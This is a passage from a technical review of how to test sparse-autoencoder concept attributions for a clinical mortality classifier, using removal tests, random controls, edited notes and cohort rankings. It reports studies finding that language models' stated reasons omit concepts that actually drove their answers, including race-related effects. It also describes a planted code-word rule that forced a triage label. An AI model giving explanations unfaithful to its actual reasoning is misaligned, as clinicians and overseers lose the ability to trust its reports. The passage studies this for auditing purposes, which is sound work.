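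The latents did worse than a random control on sufficiency. When Wu and colleagues kept only what the L1 latents contribute at the highlighted tokens, the top code's probability fell by 0.143. With SPINE latents it fell by 0.462, but with the output of a random encoder it rose by 0.029. They call this remarkable but don't explain it. One possible reason is that the random directions raise many codes at once, as their effect of 388 on the other codes suggests. The top code would then keep its probability for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Without the random encoder for comparison, a reader might have taken the drop of 0.143 for a good result.

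### Random controls in a 2026 triage study

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured the effect of removing words from the input of small language models that answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. In one task, emergency triage, the model reads a short, synthetic case description and decides whether the patient needs immediate, urgent or non-urgent care. Delaunay ranked the words by several methods, then either deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% or replaced them with a mask symbol. The figures below are changes in probability for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged over the five cut-offs.

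| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, mask symbol | Sufficiency, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.433 | 0.385 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 | −0.022 |
| SHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 | −0.065 |
| SHAP on log-odds | 0.446 | 0.400 | −0.053 |
| Random order | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.393 |

Every method easily beats the random order. Choosing between them is harder, because LIME does best when words are deleted and SHAP does best when they are masked. With only 100 inputs, split between triage and a general language task, differences of one or two hundredths are weak evidence that one method is better.

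Removing words in random order also measures how much damage the removal itself does. Most randomly chosen words are irrelevant, yet the mask symbol doubled their effect from 0.056 to 0.111, probably because the symbol was not in these models' training data. ClinicalBERT was trained on text with masked words, so masking may disrupt it less than deletion does.

Negative sufficiency means that the top words alone gave a higher probability than the whole description. Delaunay attributes this to neutral sentences diluting the evidence. The control supports this explanation, because random fragments of the same text lowered the probability sharply.

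The triage cases contain planted clinical warning signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, so Delaunay also measured what share of the top-ranked words fell in sentences containing these signs. Deleting one word at a time had the highest share, at 55%, compared with 48% for SHAP, but it scored lowest on comprehensiveness, the removal test.

In a further experiment, Delaunay instructed the model to label a routine case "immediate" if any one of three code words appeared, and included all three in the note. When the model followed this rule, deleting one word at a time placed only 64% of the code words in the top three, because the other two still triggered the rule. SHAP placed all of the code words in its top three. Comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the top-ranked words together, was 0.444 for single deletion and 0.618 for SHAP.

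Concepts can be redundant in the same way, and CAST's validation would not detect this because it compares the score with single ablations, which also miss redundant concepts. Mu and Chen report no comprehensiveness or sufficiency for CAST's attributions. They do run an experiment that blocks equal numbers of mortality-related and artifact latents during training, but it tests the labels instead of the scores and has no comparison group of random latents.

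The strength of a random control depends on which concepts it is drawn from. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), each image prediction depends on about ten concepts, so a random choice among them often includes an important one and is hard to beat. A random choice from CAST's 8,192 latents would be far too easy to beat, since most of them are barely active in any given note.

### When removal tests disagree

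*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) reports how often removal tests rate a real explanation as more faithful than a random one for the same text. Averaged over five attribution methods and four datasets, the comprehensiveness test did so 39% of the time and the sufficiency test 35%, compared with 50% for chance. Both tests treat any rise in probability as zero, which can produce ties. These count as failures and may explain part of the shortfall.

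They instead remove words partially, blanking out a share of each word's vector in proportion to its importance. This raised the figures to 53% and 46%. It also moved DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, from near the bottom of the five methods to the top. So a large average gap between real and random rankings, like the one in the triage study, doesn't guarantee that the test works for an individual patient. Partial removal is easy with an SAE, because the auditor can subtract half of a latent's contribution.

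A test can also be too easy. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares four ways of finding concepts in a classifier of retinal images. All four score 0.98 when the test adds the top concepts back, but their scores range from 0.455 to 0.954 when it deletes them. An auditor who only added concepts back would have seen no difference between the methods.

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of concepts for retinal images and also found that neither was better overall. One located the concepts better in the image, while the other was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image artifact. An auditor should therefore choose the tests before seeing any results and report the results of every test.

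### Hidden states the model never met

Removal can produce hidden states unlike any in the training data. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when parts of one hidden state replace parts of another. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also tested three common techniques in language models, including replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction, and measured a shift with all three.

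Many such shifts are harmless because later layers are insensitive to the direction of the shift. The harmful ones activate pathways that natural inputs never activate. Removing a concept could then lower the logit as expected, but through a mechanism that the model does not use in real predictions.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that the distance between an altered state and natural ones is a poor basis for discarding results. Liu planted hidden pathways in language models and tested whether such distances could identify the interventions that had used them. The distances did worse than chance in every model on a task about gender, and they did not do much better than chance on any task. Checking for unusual activity in later layers worked far better, at least when the pathway left that kind of trace.

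In the same study, at most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, relied noticeably on such activity when nobody had planted a pathway. The interventions that found hidden pathways were those that an algorithm had optimised to produce a particular answer. CAST's ablation only subtracts a fixed vector, so it is less likely to find a hidden pathway, but nobody has run Liu's test on a clinical classifier.

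The risk also grows with the number of latents removed. A sufficiency test may keep 20 latents and remove thousands, so its results are the most suspect.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with an extra training objective that keeps altered states close to natural ones. This applies to interventions that have to be learned, which CAST's does not. A more practical remedy is to repeat the test with different replacement values, because a result that appears with only one of them may be a product of the method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an experiment with the three baselines described earlier (zero, the average value, and the value from another real input). All three gave the same pattern, though the last reduced accuracy most.

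### Comparing different classifiers

Comprehensiveness depends on the classifier as well as on the explanation. Edin and colleagues compare the linear model above with one whose features contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Even if the ranking is exactly right for both, the second model scores better, only because it relies on fewer features. Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 instead of 0.75, and its sufficiency is 0.35 instead of 0.50.

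Interactions between features have a similar effect. If either of two features is enough to trigger a response, the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking can reach is lower than if the model needs both (0.6 compared with 0.925 in Edin and colleagues' examples). They also found that, on the same dataset, this upper limit averaged 0.3 for one trained language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. They list eleven published studies that compare such scores across models and may have drawn the wrong conclusions.

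They propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which is infeasible for more than about a dozen features. Edin and colleagues instead build the order one feature at a time and keep only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders with 50 concepts takes about 12,500 forward passes per note, more than ablating all of CAST's latents one by one. With 20 concepts it takes about 2,000.

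Each of CAST's SAEs has its own fine-tuned classifier, so comparing the SAEs' raw scores wouldn't show which SAE's attributions are more faithful. Comparing two scoring methods on the same note and classifier doesn't need normalisation, because the limits are the same for both.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues reduce faithfulness to two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the attribution to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If the attribution implies a change of Δ̂ in the logit and the observed change is Δ, then

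|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The other condition, validity, requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model's training covered. For changes to concepts, they accept values within the range that occurs naturally.

They conclude that SAEs fail on agreement, because a latent can help to reconstruct a hidden state without playing any causal role. Their company, Guide Labs, sells models with interpretability built in, so it benefits if methods that explain existing models look unreliable. The argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed for an SAE, but only measurement can show whether it is poor in a particular case. For CAST, the measured agreement is close for the order of the latents and loose for the size of their effects, so whether CAST fails on agreement depends on how large a discrepancy is acceptable.

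Validity is harder to judge. Most latents are zero at most tokens, so setting one to zero keeps it within its natural range. Removing 50 related latents also keeps each one in range, but that combination of zeros may never occur in a real note. The only removals used to train CAST's upper layers were those of the suppressed artifacts, so for clinical concepts CAST satisfies only the looser version of the condition.

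### A test protocol

An auditor who has the classifier and its SAE could run the following tests on 300 notes.

1. Set the pass marks before running anything. For example, the score must have the right sign for 95% of effects above 0.05, and its average error must stay below a quarter of the average effect.
2. Choose 100 notes with a predicted probability below 5%, 100 between 5% and 95%, and 100 above 95%. Report every result separately for the three groups.
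3. Replace the hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction and count how many predictions change.
4. In each note, remove one at a time the 100 latents with the largest scores, the 100 most active ones and 100 chosen at random from the rest. Compare the order, sign and size of the effects with the scores. Large effects among the random latents show how much the score overlooks.
5. Group latents that respond to the same text or describe the same illness. Remove each group as a whole and compare the effect with the sum of its scores.
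6. Remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts together and record the logit each time. Then keep only those concepts, once with the residual and once without it.
7. Repeat step 6 with 20 random rankings. Draw them from latents that are active in the same note and whose removal changes the hidden states by a similar amount.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 with values from another patient's note instead of zero.
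9. Normalise the scores before comparing one classifier with another.

Without the last step, this takes roughly 900 forward passes per note. Processing 300 notes would take one to two hours on one graphics processor at the speed Mu and Chen report for CAST.

The scores can fail one step and pass the others, and the right response depends on which step they fail. If they fail step 4 only because their sizes are wrong, the auditor can still use them to choose which latents to ablate, then report the exact effects of those ablations instead of the scores. If they fail step 5, the report should give scores only for groups of latents. If the top concepts do no better than the random ones in step 7, the audit should leave out the ranking.

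## Testing the scores by editing the note

Ablating a latent inside the model tests its score with the same dictionary that produced the score. If the latent named "palliative care" responds to something else, its score and its ablation effect can agree perfectly while both measure the wrong concept. For a check that doesn't depend on the dictionary, the auditor removes every mention of palliative care from a copy of the note, runs the classifier on both versions, and compares the change in the logit with the attribution.

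### The causal concept effect

For one note and one concept, the quantity to measure is

effect = s(original note) − s(edited note)

where *s* is the logit. If the edit removes the concept, a positive effect means that the concept raised the predicted risk, so the sign matches that of an attribution. Researchers call this the individual causal concept effect, and its average over many notes the causal concept effect. Strictly, the definition compares the original with the average over all the notes that a clinician might have written about the same patient if only the concept had been different. In practice, one edited note stands in for all of them.

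"Causal" here refers to effects on the classifier's prediction. A positive effect for palliative care means that mentioning it raises the predicted risk of death, which is not evidence that palliative care shortens lives.

An edit rarely changes only one latent, which complicates the comparison with CAST's scores. For example, deleting every reference to palliative care might lower the logit by 0.30 when the palliative-care latent's score is only +0.18, which looks much too low. Running the sparse autoencoder on both versions of the note might show that the edit also turned off latents for "comfort measures" (+0.07) and "goals-of-care discussion" (+0.04). The three scores add up to 0.29, close to the measured effect. If the palliative-care latent is still active after the edit, either the edit missed a mention or the latent is mislabeled.

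### Benchmarks built from edited texts

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a large public dataset of 15,089 texts, built from human-written edits, for comparing explanation methods. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else about the visit stayed the same. Five workers judged each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

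The researchers trained models to predict a review's star rating and measured how each edit changed the output. An explanation method's error is the average distance between the measured effects and the method's estimates. They calculated this distance in three ways, one for direction, one for size and one for both.

The measured effect of a concept depends heavily on what replaces it. With BERT, the general-purpose model behind ClinicalBERT, turning praise for the food into criticism lowered the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while deleting the praise lowered it by 0.82. CAST's scores use zero as the baseline, so an auditor should test them with deletions, not replacements.

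Most of the explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects match those of the edited version and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the original review and the match. The comparison was uneven because the baseline, unlike TCAV and ConceptSHAP, was given the aspect's new value. Still, the result suggests that auditors could run a simple check by comparing real notes that differ in one concept and are otherwise similar.

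Discharge summaries run to thousands of words, so having people edit them would be slow and expensive. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write both versions. One of its three datasets imitates posts on a medical forum. A set of rules picks a disease and then the symptoms that go with it. The language model GPT-4o turns these into a post, using an outline taken from a real post and an invented author. To make the second version, the researchers change one symptom, update anything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same outline and author. The dataset has 932 such pairs, with about 310 words per post.

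They tested eight explanation methods, none of them based on sparse autoencoders. Besides each method's error, they measured how often it correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error on the disease task | Right order on the disease task | Error on all three tasks | Right order on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching real texts, using a model trained on the same task | 0.36 | 75% | 0.34 | 74% |
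| Edits written by a language model | 0.67 | 36% | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erasing the concept from the hidden states | 0.65 | 46% | – | – |

Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP only on overall rankings, using concept vectors from TCAV. For one disease classifier, the three most influential symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. Of these, only dizziness was in ConceptSHAP's top three.

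Edits by language models did well on the restaurant reviews but poorly here. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because people and language models both edit by changing as little as possible, so comparing a model's edits with a person's mostly measures how well the model imitates a human editor. In Toker and colleagues' own datasets, a change also affects whatever depends on it. In a dataset about job applications, for example, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience.

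A minimal edit measures how the classifier responds to what the note says about one concept. An edit that also changes whatever follows from that concept estimates what the classifier would have predicted if the patient had been different. If the patient couldn't walk, for example, the physiotherapy notes would also differ, and the patient might be discharged to a nursing home instead of their own home. CAST's score holds the other concepts fixed, so a minimal edit is the right test for it. The poor result of language-model edits in this benchmark is therefore not a strong reason for an auditor to avoid them.

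### Race in clinical notes

Editing a note can reveal a concept's influence even when the scores of its latents show almost none. Ahsan and Wallace found this for race in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

The researchers first looked for latents that distinguish Black patients' discharge summaries from white patients', using each latent's highest activation in the note. The best in each model was the latent for African-American ethnicity described earlier, which also activates on words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration". On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. AUROC is the probability that a random Black patient's note scores higher than a random white patient's, so chance is 0.5. Only 4.3% of the notes state the patient's race, so the latent probably also picks up indirect signs of race.

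Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the latent affects the models' answers by strengthening it while the models processed 500 accounts of hospital stays. For each account, the models predicted whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Strengthening a latent for white patients changed the share by −0.01 and +0.09, respectively.

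This shows that the latent can have a large effect, but not that race alone produced it. The latent also fires on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may have added the concept of violence as well as race. The latents for white patients are also an imperfect control, because they came from later layers. Ahsan and Wallace took the latent for African-American ethnicity from the middle layer, but the only "white" latents they found there respond to any use of the word, including "white blood cell".

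In the next experiment, Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each note, one describing the patient as African-American and one as white, and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition. They also used a set of invented cases in which every patient should get pain medication. Both versions state a race, so the comparison isolates the effect of which race is stated. The table shows how much further the models leaned towards "Yes" for the African-American version, measured as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". The last column shows the effect of removing all the latents related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

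| Question | Model | Shift towards "Yes" for the Black version | Change in the Yes–No difference after removing the race latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five shifts are statistically significant. A shift of 0.15 raises the odds of "Yes" by 16%, and a shift of 0.51 raises them by 67%. The larger model was less likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while the smaller model was more likely to recommend it.

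The percentages in the last column refer to the whole difference between "Yes" and "No", most of which has nothing to do with race, so 2.9% does not mean that 2.9% of the racial gap disappeared. Ahsan and Wallace also measured the racial gap directly. Removing the latents reduced it by 0.05 for uterine fibroids (about a tenth of the original gap) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), and had no effect in the other three cases. Removing race latents in five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four of the five cases, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

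An auditor who had looked only at the race latents would have concluded that race hardly mattered. A low score for a concept's latents doesn't show that the model ignores the concept, because the information may be in the residual or in latents labeled as something else. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is concentrated in a few latents for simple tasks and mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones. When the simple task was to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, removing a single latent cut the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. But if a latent encodes both race and a clinical concept, removing it removes both.

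When an edit has a clear effect but the concept's latents have low scores, the audit should report the effect of the edit. Running the sparse autoencoder on both versions of the note can also help find what is missing from the scores, because it shows which latents changed, whatever their names, and how much of the change is in the residual.

### Reasons that a model states itself

A language model's written explanations of its answers to clinical questions may not be a reliable substitute for attributions, because they can omit concepts that affected the answers. In the belligerence experiment, strengthening the race latent changed many of the models' answers, but Ahsan and Wallace searched the models' stated reasoning and found no words related to race.

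Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how well stated reasons match the effects of edits. They took 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and had GPT-4o list the concepts in each case, about ten on average. For each concept, GPT-4o then wrote a version of the case with that concept removed. They used only deletions because other changes can be hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether raising a heart's ejection fraction from 30% to 35% should matter.

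Each model answered every version 50 times. The researchers measured a concept's effect as the difference between the distributions of answers with and without it, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also recorded how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between this frequency and the measured effect across the concepts in a case, so a model scores high if its explanations cite the concepts that affect its answers and omit the rest.

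GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 cases, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the order of the three models is uncertain. All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

One case illustrates a low score. A 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses treatment, and the question is which long-term care would be best. The statement that she was "alert and oriented" had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

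Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a simpler test on six newer models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named the concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted each of these concepts from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. (Their figures for the individual models average 25%.)

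Two other results in the same paper make this figure hard to interpret, although it looks like strong evidence that the other three quarters did not affect the answers. The researchers asked each question ten times unchanged, and they also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase it. The first column below shows the lowest rate at which two runs of an unchanged question can disagree, calculated from the share of runs that gave the same answer.

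| Model | Answer differs between two runs (at least) | Answer changes after a paraphrase | Answer changes after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, paraphrasing changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had cited, though a paraphrase should have no effect. If the deletion test sampled answers in the same way as the repeated runs, nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changed answers could be due to chance. The true share of cited concepts that affect the answer may then be lower than 23.3%.

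Chance may also explain a finding that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Deleting a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. They infer that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, so almost any edit can change their answer. Matton and colleagues largely avoid the problem of chance variation by comparing sets of 50 answers instead of single answers.

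It is also unclear what some of the deletions removed. In a worked example about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" are two of the three concepts credited with driving the answer. Both are conclusions the model drew and do not appear in the published case description.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

A concept can affect a model's prediction even if deleting it from the note leaves the label the same. One reason is that the label changes only when the logit crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, which corresponds to a logit of 0, the logit can fall from 2 to 0.5 without changing the label. As in the removal tests, an auditor who has the logits should compare them instead of the labels.

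Another reason is that the rest of the text may support the same conclusion. In one of Matton and colleagues' cases, a 76-year-old man has back pain, weakness in his legs and a cough that sometimes brings up blood. GPT-4o deleted the cough. The edited case still includes his 60 years of smoking a pack a day, his weight loss and the round shadows in both lungs, so it still points to lung cancer. A model might rely heavily on the cough when there is no other evidence and hardly need it here. The same redundancy makes single ablations inside the model misleading, and the same remedy applies, which is to delete the related findings together as well as separately.

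A model may also supply the missing information from general knowledge. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this and say their test measures how sensitive the output is to edits, but does not prove what happens inside the model.

A changed answer is not conclusive either. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, point out that after an edit the model may base its new prediction on a different part of the text. To check a stated reason, they instead extract the concepts it cites, then look for them in the model's hidden states or estimate their influence with a technique such as TCAV. That may be a better test of stated reasons, but it can't replace edited notes in an audit of attributions, because it relies on the kind of internal score that the auditor is trying to check.

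### What can go wrong with an edited note

Matton and colleagues judged GPT-4o's edits to be generally good, but they published examples of several faults. One edit deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near the ovary but left in a question about which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. Another, meant to hide a patient's sex, removed "man" but left "he" and "his". A third deleted the patient's body mass index along with the vital signs. GPT-4o also sometimes listed the same words as two concepts, such as "symptoms" and "reason for the medical visit", so neither could change without the other.

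Some faults are harder to spot. The man with the cough had lost 3.2 kg "in that time", meaning the two months he had been coughing. Once the cough was edited out, the phrase referred to his four weeks of back pain. The edit therefore made his weight loss look twice as fast, and rapid weight loss is itself a worrying sign. In another case, GPT-4o replaced an ultrasound result with a statement that the findings "are unknown", which few doctors would write.

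Deleting words can also leave broken sentences. Amara and colleagues warn that this makes a language model's output unstable, and prefer to replace a concept with something neutral that keeps the grammar intact. A classifier may react to broken text for reasons unrelated to the concept. The auditor can measure this with a control edit, which changes a similar number of words in a sentence that shouldn't affect the prediction. If control edits typically move the logit by 0.1, an effect of 0.08 for a concept is not evidence that the classifier relies on it.

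Discharge summaries are harder to edit than short exam questions. The same diagnosis can appear in several sections, and an edit has to change every mention. A language model that rewrites the whole note may also tidy up its headings and lists, which would affect a classifier that relies on formatting. It is safer to have the language model rewrite only the sentences that mention the concept and have a program put them back into the original note. ClinicalBERT also processes the note in chunks, so deleting a paragraph shifts all the later text relative to the chunk boundaries, which can change the logit by itself.

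Artifacts are the easiest concepts to edit. A program can replace every section heading in the test notes with neutral text of the same length, without changing any medical facts. Such edits could also show whether the classifier still uses a formatting pattern after CAST has suppressed the latents for it, which CAST's scores leave open. If the logits change much more than they do after control edits, the classifier still uses the pattern.

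Correlated findings are the hardest to test by editing. If an edit changes "walks independently" to "cannot leave bed" but the physiotherapy notes still describe the patient climbing stairs, the note contradicts itself. The classifier has probably seen few such notes in training, so its response may not reflect how it classifies real patients who can't walk. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. This measures the combined effect of the group, which the auditor should compare with the sum of the group's scores.

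Some concepts aren't stated in any sentence that an auditor could edit. In Ahsan and Wallace's data, for example, more than 95% of the notes don't mention the patient's race. Adding it to a note tests how the model responds to stated race, but a classifier could be unaffected by the word "African-American" and still respond to a pattern of diagnoses and social history that is more common among Black patients. Removing that pattern would mean rewriting the medical history. The auditor can instead compare real notes from Black and white patients with similar illnesses, although these patients may still differ in ways the notes don't record.

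## Reading the results for one patient and for a whole cohort

An auditor can report tested scores for one patient, listing the concepts that moved that patient's logit, or for a cohort, averaging each concept's scores over many patients. Mu and Chen publish cohort rankings for ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Some entries make little clinical sense, and an auditor can learn more from these than from the ones that look right.

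### The record for one decision

In CAST, the record for one patient consists of the predicted risk and the top-ranked concepts, each with its score and ICD codes. The table below shows what part of a record might look like. The concepts, example texts and codes come from Mu and Chen's appendix, but the patient and the scores are invented.

| Concept | Score | Text | Meaning of an attached code |
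|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ambulation | −0.42 | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" | Immobility syndrome |
| Soft abdomen | +0.30 | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" | Abnormal bowel sounds |
| Worsening symptoms | +0.22 | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" | COPD with exacerbation |
| Bodily functions "intact" | −0.08 | "attention / concentration : grossly intact" | Altered mental status |

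In three of the four rows, the code means roughly the opposite of the text. A clinician who read only the codes would conclude that immobility and an altered mental state had lowered this patient's risk of death. The record should therefore put the text first and leave out any code that nobody has checked.

The text should come from the patient's own note. Mu and Chen's published examples come from the notes used to train the sparse autoencoder, and they show where each latent is most active, which may not be where it affects the prediction most. Because a latent's score is a sum over tokens, the record should include the passages with the largest contributions, positive or negative. For example, a latent for metastatic disease might contribute +0.50 in the admission history and −0.35 at "no new metastases" in a scan report. A reader who saw only the total of +0.15 would think the latent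 was a minor factor, although both passages affected the prediction.

The predicted risk at the top of the record can also be misleading. To compensate for the small number of deaths, Mu and Chen weight each death about 27 times as heavily as each survival during training, which raises the predicted probabilities. Their TopK classifier at layer 11 has an expected calibration error of 0.215, so its predicted probabilities differ from observed death rates by 21.5 percentage points on average. Only 3.6% of the test patients died, so nearly all of this error must be overestimation, and the average predicted risk must be between about 18% and 25%. An auditor can correct the overall level of predicted risk by subtracting a constant from every logit, which leaves the concept scores unchanged.

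### What a cohort average hides

For the cohort ranking, Mu and Chen average each latent's signed scores over the test notes in which it is active:

average score = (sum of the latent's scores) / (number of notes where it is active)

Very different patterns can produce the same average. The table shows four invented latents in a cohort of 1,000 notes.

| Latent | Scores in the notes | Average where active | Average over all notes | Standard deviation where active |
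|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.18 in 10 notes, inactive in 990 | +0.18 | +0.002 | 0 |
| B | +0.18 in all 1,000 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |
| C | +1.80 in 100, active but close to 0 in 900 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0.54 |
| D | +0.68 in 500, −0.32 in 500 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0.50 |

Latent A has little effect across the cohort, though it may matter for ten patients. Latent C multiplies the odds of death by six for a tenth of the patients. Latent D raises the risk for half of the patients and lowers it for the rest. If these two effects were equal in size, its average would be zero and it would drop out of the ranking.

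*RHALE* (2023) gives a mathematical example of such cancellation, in which a variable raises the output in one group and lowers it equally in another. Its remedy is to report the standard deviation next to the average. *Effector* (2024), a software package for models that use tabular data, also splits the data into subgroups where an average hides too much variation. An auditor of a mortality classifier could try splitting by hospital service, because a concept may affect predictions differently for surgical and medical patients.

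Plotting every patient's score shows the same problems without any summary statistic. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, did this for a model of mortality in 14,407 people, with one dot per person for each risk factor. Some medical measurements had little importance on average but a very large effect on a few people, and these large effects always raised the predicted risk. The same could be true of acute kidney failure, which has an average score of only +0.02 in CAST.

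The denominator also determines which concepts rank highest. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that adding up a word's scores favours frequent words, because even "the" collects enough noise to rank highly. Dividing the total by the number of occurrences favours words that appear only once.

Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, ran into the second problem with 72,680 German applications for care benefits. When they averaged scores only over the texts where a phrase had a positive score, their top phrases occurred about once or twice each. Setting a minimum count did not help, because the new top phrases just met it. They got more useful lists by adding up the scores and giving extra weight to phrases that were important for one specific area of care. With one scoring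 method, Integrated Gradients, the top phrases occurred 3,383 times on average, and people judged slightly more of them to be relevant and correctly assigned (87% instead of 83%). In a removal test, however, this list did about as well as a random ranking.

A latent covers many wordings, so it is less likely than a phrase to occur only once. Mu and Chen do not report how many notes each latent is active in, so readers can't distinguish a latent like A from one like B. In some of their dictionaries, nearly every latent is active somewhere in a long note, so averaging over "active" notes means averaging over almost the whole cohort, including many notes where the latent barely fires.

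A cohort average also mostly describes survivors, who make up 96% of the test set. An auditor who wants to know why the classifier raises false alarms should average over the false alarms alone. Şerbetci and colleagues similarly explained only the cases where their model had overestimated a person's need for care.

### CAST's published rankings

Mu and Chen publish a short ranking in the main text and a longer one in the appendix. The table combines them, with italics for entries that appear only in the appendix.

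| Type of sparse autoencoder | Raises predicted risk | Lowers predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | *soft abdomen +0.21*; "COPD exacerbation" +0.15; *anxiety +0.13*; *improvement +0.09*; acute kidney failure +0.02 | mobility status −0.20; independent ambulation −0.19; *major surgical or invasive procedures −0.12*; *"intact" −0.07* |
| BatchTopK | palliative care +0.18; *lung disease +0.12* | walks independently −0.29; *mobility status −0.26*; discharge mentions −0.18; *intact bodily systems −0.11* |
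| Matryoshka | metastatic disease +0.04 | mobility status −0.13 |

The largest effects in the main ranking are what a clinician would expect. Patients who can walk unaided are less likely to die within a month, and patients receiving palliative care are more likely to. ("COPD exacerbation" is latent 6730, whose name is doubtful.)

Mu and Chen describe the main ranking as the highest-magnitude attributions and call its positive entries clinically plausible. But the ranking includes acute kidney failure, at +0.02, and leaves out three TopK concepts with much larger scores, two of which are hard to explain clinically. "Soft abdomen", at +0.21, scores higher than every positive entry in the ranking. The ranking therefore looks plausible partly because of what it leaves out.

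The appendix isn't a complete ranking either. It omits "discharge mentions", whose score of −0.18 is larger in magnitude than those of three of the six risk-lowering entries listed there. This entry needs explaining because every note in the dataset is a discharge summary, but without an example text readers can't tell what the latent responds to. An auditor can prevent such omissions by fixing a cut-off in advance and publishing every latent above it. The two rankings also give different scores, −0.20 and −0.26, for latent 7211, the mobility latent that they assign to different dictionaries.

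The three rows describe three different classifiers, so the scores of +0.21 for a soft abdomen and +0.18 for palliative care don't show that any one classifier gives more weight to the first concept.

Even the expected entries need testing. For all three walking latents in the appendix, the example text is the same standard line, "activity status : ambulatory - independent". The line comes from the section on the patient's condition at discharge. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) found that section filled in for 99.8% of 300,720 admissions at this hospital. If the latents respond only to this wording, they would not activate at a hospital that records mobility differently, and patients there who can walk would not get the reduction in predicted risk. The auditor can test this by changing the line to "walks without help" and checking whether the latents still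 activate and the logit stays the same.

### Rival explanations for the odd entries

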